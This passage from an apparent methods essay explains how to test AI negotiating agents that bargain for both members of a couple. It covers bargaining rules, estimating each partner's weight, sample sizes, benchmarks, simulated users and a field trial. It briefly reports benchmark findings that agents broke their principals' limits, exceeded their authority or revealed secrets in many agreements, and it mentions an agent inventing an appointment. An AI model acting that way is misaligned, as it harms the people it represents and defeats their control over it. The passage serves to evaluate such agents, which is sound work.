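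| Nash from a default of 0, with the fallback only as a minimum for Ben | Q | Q | Q | R |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, or worse-off partner first | R | R | S | S |
| Highest sum, ignoring fallbacks | P | P | P | P |

The second row shows the approach recommended earlier, in which Ben's alternative matters only if it is better for him than the 55 he gets from Q.

The tester should then reverse the test by keeping Ben's fallback at 0 and raising Ana's. The Nash rule switches from Q to P once her fallback passes 24. A system that chooses S when Ben's fallback is 40 but stays with Q when Ana's is 40 is giving in only to Ben.

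The reason for the fallback also matters. Ben's fallback is 40 in two versions of the case. In one, he would be content to stay because his friends live nearby. In the other, he would take Ana's bank card if they did not agree. The system may take the first reason into account, but it should stop bargaining in the second version. If it recommends S in both, it has failed a more important test than any of the calculations.

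### Estimating the weights behind many decisions

We can learn little about the Pareto weights from a single decision. In the job decision, choosing P implies that Ana's weight is at least 0.48, and choosing S implies that it is at most 0.48, so either choice leaves about half of the possible weights open. No weights select Q or R, so a system that chooses one of them probably follows a different rule or has made a mistake.

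The tester can narrow the range by offering a series of trades. A change that gives Ana 10 more points and costs Ben 15 is worth making only if her weight is above 0.6. A change that gives her 15 more and costs him 10 is worth making if her weight is above 0.4. A system that accepts only the second change behaves as if her weight were between 0.4 and 0.6.

Language models will not be perfectly consistent, so it is better to estimate the probability that the system accepts a change. A common formula is

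1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × [μ × Ana's gain − (1 − μ) × Ben's loss])),

where μ is Ana's weight and k measures how consistently the system follows the weights. With a weight of 0.4 and a k of 0.5, the system would accept a change that moves 10 points from Ben to Ana 27% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression on a few hundred such choices gives one coefficient for each partner's change in score. Ana's weight is her coefficient divided by the sum of the two. The tester wrote both partners' scores, so the scales are known, unlike those of a real couple.

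Counting how often each person gets their way is a poor test of whose preferences a system favours, because it ignores how much each person needed the outcome. Suppose a system gives Ana the car on 60 of 100 Saturdays, but she needed it more than Ben on 70 of them. A system with equal weights would have given it to her 70 times, so this one favours Ben. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, found this pattern in PROGRESA, the Mexican programme that paid mothers in poor villages. Indigenous households were more likely to receive the money, but they benefited so much more than others that the selection implied a weight 11.7% lower for them.

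The method counts only the benefits that the analyst includes. If Ben needs the car because of a bad back and the analyst leaves that out, a sensible decision to give him the car will look like favouritism.

It is also possible to estimate the rule and the weights together. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use a formula that covers several rules at once. For two people with weights w₁ and w₂ and gains u₁ and u₂, it is

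(w₁ × u₁^p + w₂ × u₂^p)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes a weighted Nash product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the worse-off person counts. With equal weights and fallbacks of 0, these three cases select P, Q and R respectively for Ana and Ben.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that comparisons between pairs of options are enough to learn both p and the weights. If a share ρ of the answers is wrong at random, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2ρ)², so testing a system that errs a quarter of the time takes four times as many as testing one that never errs. Their guarantee covers the worst case and is far too conservative for planning a test. For two people, it would require about ten million comparisons to get within ten percentage points of the best possible accuracy. A tester can instead simulate systems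 with known weights and count how many decisions are needed to recover those weights.

The weights may also change over time, especially if an agent learns from whoever uses it most. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows each person's weight to differ from one period to the next. An auditor could likewise estimate Ana's weight separately for each quarter.

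### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the tester uses disputes in which both partners have equally strong claims, so an unbiased system should side with Ana half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

2 ÷ (Ana's true share − 0.5)²

independent decisions. If the system really sides with her 60% of the time, that is about 200 decisions. At 55% it is about 800, and at 52% about 5,000.

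A couple with two such disputes a week would need almost eight years to detect the 55% bias from their own records. A developer can generate 800 disputes in a day, but running one dispute 800 times would provide less information because the answers will resemble each other. If each dispute runs ten times and the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 2.8 times as many runs, spread across about 220 different disputes. Testing several features also raises the risk of a false alarm. Five separate tests of an unbiased system have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

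### What the available test beds measure

Developers can use existing benchmarks for some of their tests. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers shared agents with several users, and two others cover parts of what personal agents do.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scheduling by giving each of five agents a private calendar and asking them to arrange five meetings, each with three participants. Moving an existing commitment carries a penalty, and a conventional program with access to every calendar calculates the schedule with the lowest total penalty. A user's excess penalty is the amount they incur beyond their share under that schedule. The fairness score is the average distance between each user's excess penalty and the group mean, so lower is better.

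Suppose Ana bears an excess of 5 and Ben an excess of 1. The mean is 3, so each of them is 2 away from it. The score would be the same if Ben had borne the 5, so a household tester has to keep the sign of each difference to show who bore more. A more serious problem is that the schedule with the smallest total burden might make Ana move everything because her appointments are slightly easier to change. The fairness score would then be perfect, since neither of them bore more than that schedule required.

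When commitments had different costs, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 84% of the meetings. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its user's calendar but had the worst fairness score, 1.376. It mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so the agents had less information for sharing the burden fairly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less but had the best fairness score, 0.627, so protecting privacy does not always reduce fairness.

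An ordinary program that sent every cost to the organiser scheduled all the meetings, with a fairness score of 0.665. A couple willing to share that much information may not need language models to negotiate their calendars. Zou and colleagues assume that agents report truthfully, so their test would not detect Ben's agent inventing an appointment.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), tests whether an agent stays within its instructions. It has 252 situations, including disputes between roommates, and Liu ran each one against seven negotiating tactics. The principal sets a limit, may require the agent to ask before accepting certain deals or sharing certain documents, and in 30% of situations tightens the limit midway. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

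The 17 open-weight models succeeded in 6% to 75% of runs, while a simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92%. Across the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. After a principal tightened the limit, 13% of agreements met the old limit but not the new one. The household equivalent would be Ben telling his agent on Tuesday that he needs Thursday evening after all, and the agent giving it away on Wednesday.

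These checks would be useful for Ana's and Ben's agents, but each run has only one principal, so an agent that took everything from the other side could get a perfect score. To adapt the benchmark, a developer could run each situation twice, with each partner as the principal in turn, then compare the breaches and add up what both partners gained. The confidentiality rules would also have to allow for facts that a partner is happy to share. Liu's scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit, which makes it harsher than current models.

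### Why predicting a household is not a test of fairness

PEMAND, the simulation of family members by Sun and colleagues, comes closest to a household in its setting. These are its main results:

| What PEMAND predicts | PEMAND | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Trips, US survey of 2017 | Average error of 2.38 trips | 3.07 |
| Trips, Puget Sound survey of 2023 | Average error of 1.99 trips | 2.75 |
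| Moving home, US survey of 2021–2023 | 79% correct | 74% |

These predictions are good, but they show little about how families bargain. In the Puget Sound data, adding up the members' separate proposals gave an average error of 3.10 trips, and letting the agents discuss them reduced it only to 3.05. The moderator then lowered the error to 2.59, and further training lowered it to 1.99. That training rewarded discussions that ended close to what the real household had done. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the bargaining itself.

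Suppose ten couples all have Ana's and Ben's scores, and eight of them stayed put because the husband had the final say. A simulator that always predicts S would be right 80% of the time. A system that applied the Nash rule and recommended Q would fail to match the decisions of at least those eight couples, although it would serve the wives better. PEMAND also tells each agent whether it plays the household lead, which may help PEMAND predict decisions in families where one person dominates.

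A developer could still use such a simulator to flag possible bias. If an agent that is supposed to weigh both partners equally recommends the outcome the simulator predicts in nearly every dispute, it may have learned to favor the partner who usually wins. These matches alone would not prove bias, because many couples already decide fairly.

### Why simulated people are weak evidence

Testers often have a language model play the user, which is cheap but unreliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer service tasks. On a scale of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator 76.0. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agents too favourably,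 with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. A simulated Ana might therefore accept a bad deal and rate it as fair.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relies on them could miss problems that most affect these speakers' households.

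Giving the simulator more information about a person helps less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), language models simulated real people using each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's own was only about 0.20. Accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts such as age, sex and income, and 0.629 for random answers.

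Simulated users can distort swap tests. If a simulated Ana becomes more accommodating when the tester changes her sex to female, the result will look like bias in the agent even if it came from the simulator. Newer models may not solve this problem, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Scripted users with fixed scores and fixed answers are safer for swap tests, but simulated users can still help find crashes and strange behaviour before real people take part.

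### A trial with real couples

Only a field trial can show how the agents affect a relationship. One workable design is to recruit about 350 couples and randomly give half of them negotiating agents for 12 weeks. The others would get a shared calendar with the same reminders, so that any difference came from the negotiation. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It should cover only small, reversible decisions such as car use, chores and free evenings, and both partners should have the same model. Scripted tests can measure the effect of unequal models without putting a real partner at a disadvantage.

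Each partner would separately agree to take part. The trial would use the private safety questions and neutral refusals described earlier, but trained staff rather than a model should review the answers.

Before each week's bargaining, both partners would privately score the options. Afterwards, each would answer a few questions on their own phone: whether they were satisfied, whether the agreement was fair, whether they had felt free to refuse, and how satisfied they thought the other was. Neither the other partner nor the agents would see the answers. The trial should also record each partner's free hours and personal spending, because someone who has learned to expect little may be satisfied with a poor deal.

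*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* provides a template for the questionnaire and the analysis. Participants negotiated in pairs, rated their own satisfaction and estimated the other side's. With the AI's help, their ratings of their own satisfaction were 0.74 points higher, but their estimates of the other side's rose by only 0.35. The researchers accounted for the effect that two people in a pair have on each other's answers. A trial with couples must do the same, because counting 350 couples as 700 independent people would make the results look more certain than they are.

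The same experiment shows why equal acceptance rates are weak evidence of equal treatment. Men accepted the AI's proposals 93.0% of the time and women 91.8%. But with only 144 people in the comparison, the odds of acceptance for men could have been anywhere from 0.29 to 5.14 times those for women. People may also accept a proposal to avoid an argument, which is more likely between partners than between strangers.

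The main result should be the private outcomes of the worse-off partner in each couple and the gap between the partners. If Ben gains 20 points and Ana loses 10, the couple's average rises by 5, which hides her loss. The researchers should also report how many couples had a partner who ended up worse off than similar people in the other group, and decide before the trial how many would be too many.

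Researchers should contact all participants again after six months, including those who stopped using the agents. The partners who lose most may be the first to quit, so analyzing only the couples who stayed could make the agents look fairer than they were.
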